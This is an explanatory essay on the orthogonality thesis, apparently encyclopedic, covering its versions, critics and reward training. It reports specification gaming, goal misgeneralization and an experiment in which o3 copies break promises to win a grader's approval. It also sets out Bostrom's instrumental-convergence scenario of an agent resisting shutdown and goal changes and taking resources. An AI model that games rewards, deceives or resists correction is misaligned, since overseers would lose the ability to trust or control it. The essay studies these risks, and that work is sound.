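# The orthogonality thesis: how easily can capable agents pursue arbitrary goals?

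## Intelligence, final goals and training by reward

The orthogonality thesis, a claim in the philosophy of artificial intelligence, holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, nearly every point would represent a possible mind if Bostrom is right. The thesis matters in practice because people may one day build machines much more intelligent than themselves, and on Bostrom's view that intelligence alone would not guarantee that the machines were wise or kind.

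Several terms in the orthogonality thesis have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech, and how plausible the thesis sounds depends a good deal on those meanings.

### Agents and their goals

An agent is something that chooses its actions for the sake of their results. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes what this would mean for a trained neural network. The network would have internal representations of outcomes it could influence and of which actions lead to which outcomes. It would consistently use both to pick actions that it predicts will lead to a favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. This account doesn't require feelings or consciousness, and "wanting", applied to a machine, is shorthand for this pattern of choice. Ngo and his colleagues considered it an open question how far existing networks fit the description.

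A final goal is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final one. The usual illustration is the paperclip maximizer. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes an early version, a superintelligence whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. A superintelligence here is an intellect far beyond the best human brains in practically every field. Such a machine would also pursue steel, money and factories, but only as means to make paperclips. It would stop pursuing steel if it found a better material, but it would have no comparable reason to give up paperclips, because they serve no further goal.

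The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Most people value their own survival for itself, while the paperclip maximizer would keep itself running only so that it could make more paperclips. Bostrom made the example silly on purpose because he wanted a goal that was "completely arbitrary", with no trace of the motives that evolution gave to humans.

### Intelligence as skill with means

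By intelligence, Bostrom means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". An agent is intelligent in this sense if it is good at finding ways to reach its goals, whether or not those goals are worthwhile. For example, a paperclip maximizer that runs short of steel shows intelligence when it works out how to buy a mine and outwits the rival bidders.

Wisdom and good judgement differ from intelligence because, in ordinary use, they include choosing ends worth pursuing. Bostrom illustrates the difference with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures as anyone does, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but argues that the man could still be intelligent,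 since he might plan with great foresight and skill to move every painful appointment to a Tuesday.

This definition settles the argument in advance to some extent. Anyone who counts good values as part of intelligence will reject the thesis, and the disagreement is then largely about what the word means. Bostrom defends the definition on the grounds that means-end skill is what matters for predicting what a system will do, since a machine could fall short of every standard of good judgement and still be very powerful. The definition leaves open the factual question of whether this skill and decent goals tend to occur together in the minds that people actually build.

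### Training by reward

The answer to that question depends on how machines acquire their goals. Engineers usually train a modern AI system rather than write a goal into it as a line of code, and one of the main training methods is reinforcement learning.

The system is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine how likely it is to take each action in each situation. At first its actions are close to random. The network acts, the situation changes, and a program computes a number called the reward. In the standard notation the reward is *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), a function of the situation *s*, the action *a* and the new situation *s′*. The training algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly so that actions that led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. This cycle repeats, often millions of times.

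Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to determine which behaviour to strengthen. The word can mislead because it suggests a treat that the system enjoys or works for. A system can learn to behave in ways that reliably receive reward without representing reward internally at all.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case of a reward favouring something its designers did not intend. ChatGPT offered users a "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI trained with a reward meant to encourage a playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company later checked, this reward tended to score answers mentioning goblins or gremlins above answers to the same problem without them. Mentions of these creatures became more common, even in answers without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only with it. Training strengthens the behaviour that the reward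 actually favours, and that behaviour can spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

A fondness for goblins is a habit, but the standard example of something closer to a goal comes from the video game CoinRun. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where a character starts at the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finds a coin at the far right. Touching the coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. Once the agents were good at this, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged and jumped competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end of the level.

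The designers' goal, the reward and the agent's learned goal are easy to confuse, but they were different here. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin. The reward was a number that a program issued when the agent touched the coin. Judging by its behaviour, the agent's learned goal was to move right. In training, an agent heading for the coin and an agent heading right would have done the same things and collected the same reward, so the reward could not lead the algorithm to favour one over the other. "Move right" may not be the correct description of what the agent learned, since "reach the end wall" fits most of the evidence equally well. Langosco's group tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going.

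In CoinRun, the reward matched the designers' intention fairly well, but the agent learned a different goal. The reward itself can also differ from what the designers intended. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, describe a boat in a racing game that was rewarded for the points it earned. It learned to circle a harbour collecting points, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. Researchers call the boat's failure specification gaming and CoinRun's goal misgeneralization. The two can be distinguished by the reward, which was high for the boat but low for the agent that ran past the coin.

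In a second game from Langosco and colleagues, an instrumental goal apparently turned into a final one. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests instead, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of the keys were now useless.

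Such failures are not inevitable. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it wherever it was. But the remedy works by including cases where the wanted and unwanted goals call for different behaviour, so designers have to think of those cases first.

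This is especially hard for one rival goal, which is to get the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a system's outputs. As long as the grader approves what the designers intended, a system with this goal behaves the same as one with the intended goal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's language model o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each on invented documents. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty; in the other set, the preferences were swapped. The copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. With a version from late in the run, the copy that had learned that the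 grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. So the model had become more sensitive to the grader's preferences during training. The experiment cannot show whether approval had become a final goal or remained a means to something else, and the paper's definition of "reward-seeking" covers both.

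### Aligned, unaligned and merely mistaken

Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". The definition covers the AI's motives but not its ability. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. By Christiano's definition the assistant is still aligned, because it is trying to buy what its employer wants and is only mistaken about what that is.

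An unaligned agent, by contrast, competently pursues goals that its makers or users do not want pursued. The paperclip maximizer is the extreme case, and the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin is a very mild one. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish misalignment from mistakes. Their example of a mistake is an AI that jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral, an error that better information would prevent.

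An unaligned agent remains unaligned when it gets better information, and its behavior may get worse. Ngo and colleagues imagine an agent with two parts, one that predicts what each plan would lead to and one that scores the predicted results. Improving the predictor should reduce blunders. But if the scoring part is biased towards the wrong results, a better predictor makes the agent more effective at bringing them about.

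The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart by observing an agent than they are to define. In a small grid world, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path: that it was pursuing a goal, or that it was following a rule without one. They put the probability of goal-directedness at 0.9999 for an agent that went to its target's former location, and at about 0.07 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started from a different square. The method is practical only in tiny worlds because the calculation quickly becomes unmanageable in larger ones.

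Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried something that scales better. They gave language models the same tasks many times over and split the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs from one attempt to the next, and variance is the part that changes. Variance made up a larger share of the error when the models reasoned or acted for longer. Hägele's group concludes that failures of capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring, but the models were from 2025, and the measure is only a rough guide to goals because a model with a false belief can give the same wrong answer every time without having any unwanted goal.

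### Why an odd goal could matter to anyone else

Bostrom also argues for instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, because some means help with nearly every goal. A paperclip maximizer and a machine devoted to calculating the digits of pi would both do better with more energy and materials, and both would fail if someone switched them off or rewrote their goals. People could do either of those things, and they also use resources that the machine could use. But an agent may have little reason to expand if it lacks the technology to turn resources easily to its purposes, or if it faces rivals of similar power. An odd goal is therefore mainly a concern in a sufficiently powerful system, where it could put the agent in conflict with everyone.

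Some agents learn through self-play, in which they play against, or set tasks for, copies or earlier versions of themselves. The reward in such training may have very little to do with anything people value. Does greater capability constrain an agent's goals, and if not, how easily do unwanted goals arise?

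## What Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom claims that intelligence hardly limits an agent's final goals. He describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and then writes that "more or less any level of intelligence" could "in principle" go with "more or less any final goal". The strength of his claim depends on the qualifiers "more or less" and "in principle".

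### Possible agents on a graph

The claim is very broad because it covers all "possible agents". Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space containing every mind that could exist, in which human minds form one small, tight cluster. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the television comedian Benny Hill seem to have had very different personalities, but their brains were nearly identical, so their minds lie close together in this space. An alien would lie further out, although evolution would probably have given it some concern with food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. Bostrom finds it easy to conceive of one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A tendency among learned people to be curious or kind may therefore be evidence only about human minds.

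Each point on the graph of intelligence and goals represents "a logically possible artificial agent", meaning one whose description contains no contradiction. Agents with the goal of counting sand might range from a machine that often loses count to a superintelligence that reorganises the planet to count accurately. Bostrom sees no contradiction in the superintelligent version, because a search for good plans can serve any goal. But the graph doesn't show how many agents of each kind exist or ever will.

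The phrase "in principle" can be read in two ways. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a stronger reading, that nearly any pairing of goal and intelligence could exist in every environment, from a weaker one, that for nearly any pairing there is some environment where it could exist. The paper's counterexamples depend on the agent's environment, so they count only against the stronger reading. The weaker reading seems closer to what Bostrom meant, since a pairing that could exist somewhere is possible in principle.

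### The exceptions

Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for very complex motivations. Bostrom also suggests that to have a goal, an agent may need to integrate it with the way it makes decisions, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A thermostat with a moral code stored in its memory does not have moral goals, because the text has no effect on when it turns on the heating. Finally, a mind that can modify itself might not stay intelligent for long if it had an urgent desire to be stupid.

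Bostrom called these constraints "weak" in 2012. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that they are strong enough to defeat his basic point, because for any given mind, innumerable purposes are too complex to comprehend, and logic and physics would make innumerable others self-defeating. The counting is right, since a finite memory can hold only finitely many goals and there is no limit to how many one could describe. But this does little to weaken Bostrom's conclusion, because goals like making paperclips or counting sand take only a few words to describe, and a highly intelligent agent would have ample memory for them. The essay also grants that final goals could vary much more than experience of humans and animals would suggest.

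Bostrom restated the thesis in *Superintelligence* (2014) with small changes. *How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* compares the two versions. He changed "weak constraints" to "some qualifications" and dropped the phrase about agents freely varying. The same chapter opens with a looser version. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, quote a passage there in which intelligence and final goals are "independent variables" and "any level of intelligence" can go with any final goal. In place of "more or less", the passage has only a parenthesis about caveats. A reader could reasonably take "independent variables" to mean that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among real agents, which is a different claim. Sarma and Hay warn that this is "not a free orthogonality". A system for sorting family photographs needs algorithms for vision rather than for algebra, so its goal affects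 which abilities it must have.

Stronger readings have persisted. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) dismisses the paperclip scenario as highly unrealistic because it assumes "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, which the paper equates with the thesis. But Bostrom's formulation does not require the two to be separate within any one mind. An agent whose knowledge and values developed together, and could not have existed apart, would still occupy a point on the graph. Refuting the thesis would require showing that this entanglement rules out a wide range of goals for every possible intelligent mind. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) stays closer to Bostrom, taking him to mean roughly that making a system very capable "doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goals".

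In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong defends the thesis but first concedes that, "taken literally", it is false, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. The reference can be direct, as when an agent wants to be much less efficient, or indirect, as when it wants to impress people who would like it to be less efficient. Another of his examples uses a Gödel statement, which for a consistent system of mathematical reasoning is a true sentence that the system cannot prove. An agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become, but if it became that being, it would be unable to prove the statement.

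Armstrong excludes all goals of this kind, as well as goals so complex that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to check. He allows impossible goals, because the agent only has to be able to pursue a goal, not achieve it. For example, an agent could try to disprove *modus ponens*, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". It would quickly realise that this means proving classical logic inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted.

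Armstrong also drops "freely vary", because he thinks free variation over time would be hard to define. He treats the thesis as a claim about which agents can exist. Since one can always make an agent stupider, he regards the less intelligent half of the graph as uninteresting. This fits a little awkwardly with Bostrom's worry about simple systems and complex goals, but few people are concerned about unintelligent machines with complex goals. Armstrong's remaining claim is that "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", subject to the two exclusions. He does not claim to prove this for agents that people could actually build. For those he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on final goals, which he thinks keeps nearly all of the practical implications. His version is easier to assess than Bostrom's because he names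 the excluded goals.

### Why Bostrom speaks of intelligence and not rationality

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to include standards for what one ought to want. John Danaher, in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), gives the example of someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher might call this person irrational, whereas an economist would usually ask only whether the person's motives are consistently ordered and whether the actions follow from them. Bostrom's notion of intelligence is closer to the economist's notion of rationality, but it also requires great skill at getting what one wants.

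The man who ignores future Tuesdays is a better test case than the grass-counter because Parfit (1984), who describes him in *Reasons and Persons*, rules out every ordinary mistake. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is merely part of a conventional calendar. Parfit was arguing against followers of the philosopher David Hume, who held that a desire is open to rational criticism only if it involves some fault in reasoning about what is true. The man's beliefs are not mistaken, yet he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason, and Parfit concludes that this is irrational.

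Philosophers still disagree about whether the man is irrational. Sharon Street defended him by imagining that he stays indifferent during Tuesday itself, feeling the pain with something like the detachment of a Buddhist monk on hot coals. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) replies that such a man is not really suffering on Tuesdays, and offers him a choice that removes the detachment. He can suffer intensely on a Tuesday while a machine makes him believe it is Wednesday, or suffer moderately on a real Wednesday. If he picks the Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he picks the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever. Bostrom doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the man could plan equally well either way.

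Bostrom reasons about morality in the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would act on them, an agent could still be excellent at planning but lack the ability to understand those facts.

The narrow definition of intelligence makes the thesis harder to use in a larger argument. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the standard argument for existential risk from AI also assumes that machines may become intelligent enough to escape human control. They hold that this assumption needs a broader notion, general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis needs the instrumental one, so the two premises do not fit together, though this does not refute the thesis itself.

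### Hume and the beliefs that might motivate

Danaher's "motivating belief objection" is that intelligence might still lead to good goals through beliefs. More intelligent agents presumably have more true beliefs. If certain true beliefs, such as beliefs about what is right, necessarily motivate whoever holds them, then a sufficiently intelligent agent would have certain goals.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* explains, Hume's theory of motivation holds that beliefs cannot motivate an agent without a desire. Two people may both believe that giving to famine relief is a duty, yet one writes a cheque to Oxfam and the other has no inclination to give. Opponents reply that the second person must have some competing motive or differ from the first in some other belief. According to the encyclopedia, Hume's view is probably still dominant, but prominent philosophers,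 including Thomas Nagel and Thomas Scanlon, have rejected it.

Bostrom welcomes Hume's support but does not want to depend on it, so he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves. One is that the agent might have stronger desires. It could be motivated by a moral belief and still make paperclips because it wanted them more. Danaher expects a staunch believer in moral facts to reply that true moral beliefs would overwhelm any other motive. That position would be unusual, since according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, contemporary philosophers apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides other motives.

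A better objection is that an agent of this kind does have some moral motivation, so its goals are slightly more constrained than the thesis suggests. One commenter on *Superintelligence 9*, a 2014 post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, argued that the reply amounts to saying Hume was close enough to right that the difference doesn't matter. Bostrom may need no more than that to predict what a powerful agent would do.

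He also suggests, in what is probably his best reply, that an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs in question. A machine could know all about metallurgy and markets without forming any view on whether it is wrong to break a promise. If it dealt with people, it would need to know what they consider wrong, but it could know this without agreeing with them. Danaher, who is inclined to accept one version of the objection, still finds this reply hard to defeat. It only requires Bostrom to deny that superintelligent machines must have true beliefs on every subject.

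Bostrom also suggests that a mind might be so alien that it contained nothing that works like human beliefs or desires. Danaher finds such a machine hard to imagine, and it does sound odd to say that something has a final goal but nothing like a desire. Armstrong's informal test for having a goal makes this a little less odd. He counts an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions, so a system that ended up making ice cream in any circumstances would have that as one of its goals, however it worked inside. But Bostrom says only that the thesis would hold if someone could build such a mind for any given goal, and he gives no reason to think that anyone could.

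### Possible, easy and likely

The most important qualification in the 2012 paper is in its fourth footnote. Bostrom explains there that the thesis implies nearly any combination of final goal and intelligence is logically possible, but not that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligence "some arbitrary or human-respecting final goal", even for people who already knew how to build the intelligent part. This applies to paperclips as much as to human welfare, so an engineer who wanted a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could not infer from the thesis that she would be able to make one.

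Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom does write that simple goals such as counting sand would be easier to give an AI than human-like values. In his conclusion, he says it is "probably technically easier" to build a superintelligence that values only calculating the decimals of pi than one that values human welfare. By 2014 he had strengthened this to "technically a lot easier", and he added that without a special effort the first superintelligence might have some such "random or reductionistic" goal. This doesn't contradict the footnote, since one goal can be easier to give an AI than another while both are hard. But these are claims about engineering and need their own support.

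These claims would be plausible if engineers wrote goals as code, because a program that calculates pi is short and nobody knows how to write one that defines human welfare. It is less clear whether they hold when engineers train agents by reward. Getting a coin is about as simple as a goal can be, but the CoinRun agents learned to run to the right instead. That result gives some support to Bostrom's worry that agents may acquire simple goals nobody intended, but it doesn't support the idea that designers could easily install a simple goal of their choice.

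The thesis does not imply that bad goals are likely. Armstrong points out that a specific team will build the first AIs, using specific methods and with specific goals in mind, and that those methods will probably focus on a narrow target in the space of goals. The team may miss the target, or hit it and later realise that it wanted something else. How often either happens depends on the methods, which the thesis does not cover. Armstrong concludes that the thesis's relevance for designers is "mainly limited to a warning" that they cannot rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

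The thesis also doesn't imply that all goals are equally likely. They can't be, because there are infinitely many possible goals, and if each had the same probability, the total would be zero or infinite instead of one. Bostrom lists ways to predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers are competent, it will have the goal they chose. If it starts as a software copy of a human brain, it may inherit that person's motives, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Either method would make some goals far more probable than others at the same level of intelligence.

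The thesis is also compatible with objective morality. As Armstrong remarks, someone who denies that there are moral facts may find it too obvious to need defending, but accepting it does not require denying moral facts or adopting the relativist view that right and wrong vary with the culture or the person. The thesis concerns what agents could want, not what they ought to want. People who think cruelty is objectively wrong already accept that cruel people exist. They can likewise accept that a superintelligence might destroy a city to count its sand, and that this would be wrong.

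## Four versions of the thesis, from possible to easy

Writers use "orthogonality thesis" for at least four claims. All four deny some connection between intelligence and goals, but the first is about all possible agents, the second about how complicated such agents need to be, the third about a particular method of building them, and the fourth about the agents people actually build.

Bostrom's own claim is the weak form of the thesis, that for almost every final goal and almost every level of intelligence, there is at least one possible agent that combines them. The claim holds even if such an agent would be absurdly expensive or nobody ever finds out how to build it.

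### The strong form and the paperclip payment

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, adds a claim about difficulty for tractable goals, meaning goals that a reasoner with realistic time and computing power could find good ways to achieve. In the weak form, because making paperclips is tractable, there is a possible agent that does it for its own sake. The strong form adds that "the agent is as tractable as the goal". For every tractable goal, at least one possible agent has it as a final goal and need be no more complicated, inefficient or blind to its own workings than achieving the goal requires.

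Arbital explains this with a thought experiment. Suppose aliens came to Earth and credibly offered a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip that people made. People would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. They would estimate how many each plan would produce and look for one that produced a lot. They would also remember to harvest food, because starving people make few paperclips. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anyone wants to know. An agent that simply wanted paperclips could therefore do the same calculations and make paperclips at least as well as people who were paid to.

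*Orthogonality*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, If Anyone Builds It, makes the same point with tiny titanium cubes. Someone who had to sell cubes to feed a family wouldn't stop making them just because they are boring. The page argues that for every mind that could make cubes efficiently for pay, there is another possible mind in which the same calculations drive its actions directly, without pay as the motive.

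The thought experiment also shows how the strong form could be false. Perhaps an intelligent agent could keep wanting paperclips only if it had a defect that both stopped it from noticing how pointless they are and made it a poor planner. The paid agent would not need this defect, so it would make more paperclips. The strong form would then be false, although the weak form would still be true at the defective agent's level of intelligence.

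Arbital defines the strong form so that it could turn out to be false. It counts only the difficulty of finding actions that achieve a goal as part of that goal's difficulty. An agent may also have to work out how to keep wanting paperclips, or how to build a successor that wants them, and this difficulty is not counted. If that turned out to be hard for paperclips and easy for kindness, the strong form would be wrong.

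The claim can be made more precise if the length of an agent's program measures how complicated the agent is. For intelligence *k* and goal *G*, the strong form then says roughly that some program exists with

length(*k*, *G*) ≈ length(*k*) + length(*G*) + constant

A goal that takes longer to describe makes the program longer, but no goal lengthens the intelligent part. Length is an imperfect measure, since a short program can be too slow to be useful, and it doesn't settle how much inefficiency the strong form allows. In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximizer would have to be perhaps 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with the same resources. Paul Christiano, who doubts that anyone should be very confident of the claim, had assumed a stricter standard, under which the efficiency gap shrinks towards zero as systems become more sophisticated.

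### Goals and designs that do not fit

Some goals fail the payment test because nobody could achieve them at any price. If aliens offered a galaxy for making the number of apples on a table both even and odd, no one could earn it, because the goal contradicts itself. Arbital's other example uses SHA-512, a standard procedure that scrambles any piece of data into a number 512 binary digits long. The goal is to make the scrambled version of the state of the whole universe come out as zero as often as possible. This goal isn't contradictory, but nobody would have any idea which actions would help. The strong form doesn't claim that an agent could pursue goals like these well. An agent that wanted them would do as badly as anyone paid to pursue them.

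Armstrong's version of the thesis allows contradictory goals, but the strong form is about how well an agent could perform, so it applies only to goals that are possible to achieve.

Arbital also excludes goals that require the agent to think in a particular way, such as "make paperclips for some reason other than valuing paperclips." The payment test works because an outcome, such as a pile of paperclips, is the same whatever the agent's motive, but this goal also specifies the motive.

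However, a particular agent design may not work with every goal. Arbital's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that needs enormous computing power and chooses its actions by their expected effect on its own inputs, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to adapt AIXI-tl to want large diamonds to exist in the outside world, because its design lets it care only about those inputs. This is consistent with the thesis, which requires only that some possible agent wants diamonds.

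This limits what an engineer can learn from the thesis. She might accept the strong form, which implies that an elegant diamond-maximizer could exist, and still have only designs that cannot pursue diamonds as a goal.

### Process orthogonality

Even the strong form is about finished agents and leaves open how anyone would make them. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that people who use the thesis to support claims about risk have relied on an extra assumption about that process. They often wrote of "loading a utility function" (a rule that gives each outcome a score) into a system, as if engineers would build the intelligence first and add a goal afterwards. Garfinkel calls this assumption process orthogonality, meaning that giving a system capabilities and giving it goals are independent processes.

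*Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* restates the definition because it is unclear what "orthogonal" means for processes. Process orthogonality is true of a method for developing an intelligent system with goals if the method meets two conditions. It must involve two subprocesses, possibly running at the same time, one of which builds intelligence and the other goals. It must also be possible to vary greatly how much intelligence the first produces, or which goals the second produces, without much effect on how well the other subprocess works.

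Process orthogonality can therefore be true of one method and false of another. The post's clearest positive example is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game and scores the results. Reversing the sign of every score would give a program that was very good at losing. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was different because its search depended on many rules of thumb about chess that its designers had built in. A machine could surely play suicide chess, where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, as well as Deep Blue played ordinary chess, but the engineers could not have built one by changing only Deep Blue's objective. So the weak form can be true of a goal even when process orthogonality is false of a particular method.

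The answer is less clear for pretrained language models. Training on a huge body of text might supply most of their abilities, and later training most of their goals. If so, process orthogonality would be mostly true for them. The post treats this as an open empirical question. Garfinkel rejects process orthogonality as a general rule, arguing that an agent's goals and abilities usually take shape together.

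Arbital describes a more modest claim, which it calls value loadability: humans could feasibly use at least one method that lets them choose an advanced agent's goal. If true, this would be very good news for a careful team that knew which goal and method to choose. It would help less if the method was slow or expensive and competitors were using another one.

### The no-correlation reading

The boldest reading is about the agents that people will in fact build. It says that among these agents, intelligence tells an observer nothing about goals. In the notation of probability, for every goal *G* and level of intelligence *k*,

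P(*G* | *k*) = P(*G*)

The left side is the probability that an agent has goal *G* given that its intelligence is *k*, and the right side is the probability that it has *G* when its intelligence is unknown. The name of the thesis suggests this reading, since statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated".

It doesn't follow from the weak form, because people don't build agents by picking at random from all possible agents. The discussion of *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* includes an analogy of Garfinkel's. Almost all the possible ways to put together a car would leave it without a steering wheel, but we can infer very little from this about the cars on the road, because manufacturers want their cars to steer. Similarly, if developers of highly intelligent machines take more care over goals than developers of simple ones, intelligence and good goals could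 be strongly correlated even though every combination of intelligence and bad goals remains possible.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues for a less comforting correlation, in which agents whose goals call for more intelligence have an advantage among those that survive and compete. Despite the title, this seems to bear more directly on the no-correlation reading than on the strong form, since agents with such goals could come to outnumber paperclip maximizers even if paperclip maximizers were no harder to design.

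The no-correlation reading is also less alarming than it sounds. If people built only kind machines, at every level of intelligence, knowing a machine's intelligence would reveal nothing about its goals, and the equation would hold exactly. To conclude that a superintelligence would almost certainly be hostile, one must also assume that people will build AI in a way that makes its goals something like a random draw from all possible goals, very few of which suit human beings. None of the four versions includes that assumption.

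### An example with numbers

Suppose there are only 100 possible designs for an agent that plans as well as a top logistics manager, and engineers can build all of them. Goal *G* is making paperclips for their own sake. Ninety-nine of the designs produce agents with other goals and cost $1 billion each. One produces an agent with goal *G* and costs $5 billion, because the agent loses interest in paperclips without an elaborate extra mechanism. Any of the other 99 agents would make paperclips just as well if someone paid it.

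The weak form is true of *G* at this level of ability, because one way is enough. The strong form is false, because the extra $4 billion pays for making the agent want paperclips and doesn't make it better at producing them.

Now suppose the mechanism is unnecessary, so the agent that wants paperclips costs $1 billion like the others. The strong form is then true of *G*. But still only one in 100 ways of building an agent produces one that wants paperclips. An engineer who chose blindly would get that agent 1% of the time, and one who knew which way produced it could avoid it.

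Process orthogonality depends on whether a team can change an agent's goal and keep its ability. Suppose ten of the 100 ways lead to *G*, all equally difficult. The 100 ways might be every pairing of ten techniques for building ability with ten techniques for setting goals, one of which sets *G*. A team that wanted a different goal could then change only the goal-setting technique. Or the 100 ways might be separate recipes that each shape ability and goal together, ten of which happen to lead to *G*. The team would then have to start again with a different recipe. Process orthogonality is true only in the first case, although the number of ways to reach *G* and their difficulty are the same in both.

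Checking the no-correlation reading requires comparing agents at different levels of intelligence. Suppose companies build 1,000 agents of this ability and 1,000 much more intelligent ones. The reading is true if 20 in each group want paperclips and all other goals are equally common in the two groups. It is false if 20 of the less intelligent agents want paperclips but either 200 or none of the more intelligent ones do. Any of these results could occur whether ten ways lead to *G* or only one, because the results also depend on which ways the companies use and how often.

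### The charge of equivocation

Critics charge that arguments for AI risk exploit the fact that the different versions of the thesis share a name. They say that defenders, when challenged, prove only that an intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible, but then discuss the danger as if they had shown that such an agent is likely, or even that intelligence and goals are unrelated, so that a friendly superintelligence would be a fluke. Philosophers call this switch between a weaker and a stronger claim a motte-and-bailey argument.

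A commenter on Arbital makes a similar complaint, that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they apply it. His example is an agent with circular preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Defenders told him that such preferences don't count as goals. He replied that intelligence might turn out to exclude other goals too, in ways nobody has discovered yet. If the thesis covers only the goals that powerful agents can have, it is a tautology. He was told that the arguments that depend on the thesis need only a few particular agents, and that a friendly superintelligence and a paperclip maximizer should both still be possible even if circular preferences are ruled out. This is a fair answer for the weak form, but it leaves the thesis with no claim about how large the space of possible goals is, and the idea of a random draw depends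 on that.

Bostrom's 2012 paper mostly withstands the charge because he separates what is possible from what is easy in a footnote. But in one passage he writes of "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", and a statistician would take "independence" to mean no correlation. He probably did not mean that, since the same sentence says people may still be able to predict how a superintelligence would behave, but a hurried reader could easily think he did.

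The charge applies slightly better to Armstrong. He opens with a list of scientists ranging from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton, and takes it as a hint that high intelligence does not strongly affect people's ethics. This is evidence about actual people, and a few selected examples can show that brilliant people are sometimes cruel, but not how often.

Armstrong mainly argues against what he calls convergence, the view that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals. He thinks this is very unlikely, because every attempt to build one with some other goal would have to fail, even if the builders knew about the problem and tried to avoid it. But suppose that 95 out of 100 such machines were kind whatever their makers wanted, and the other five had goals of every sort. Convergence would be false, but intelligence would still be a fairly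 good guide to goals. So Armstrong's conclusion that there are "no shortcuts" to finding out what an intelligent agent wants is stronger than his argument supports, though his warning to designers is more careful.

### What the thesis was for

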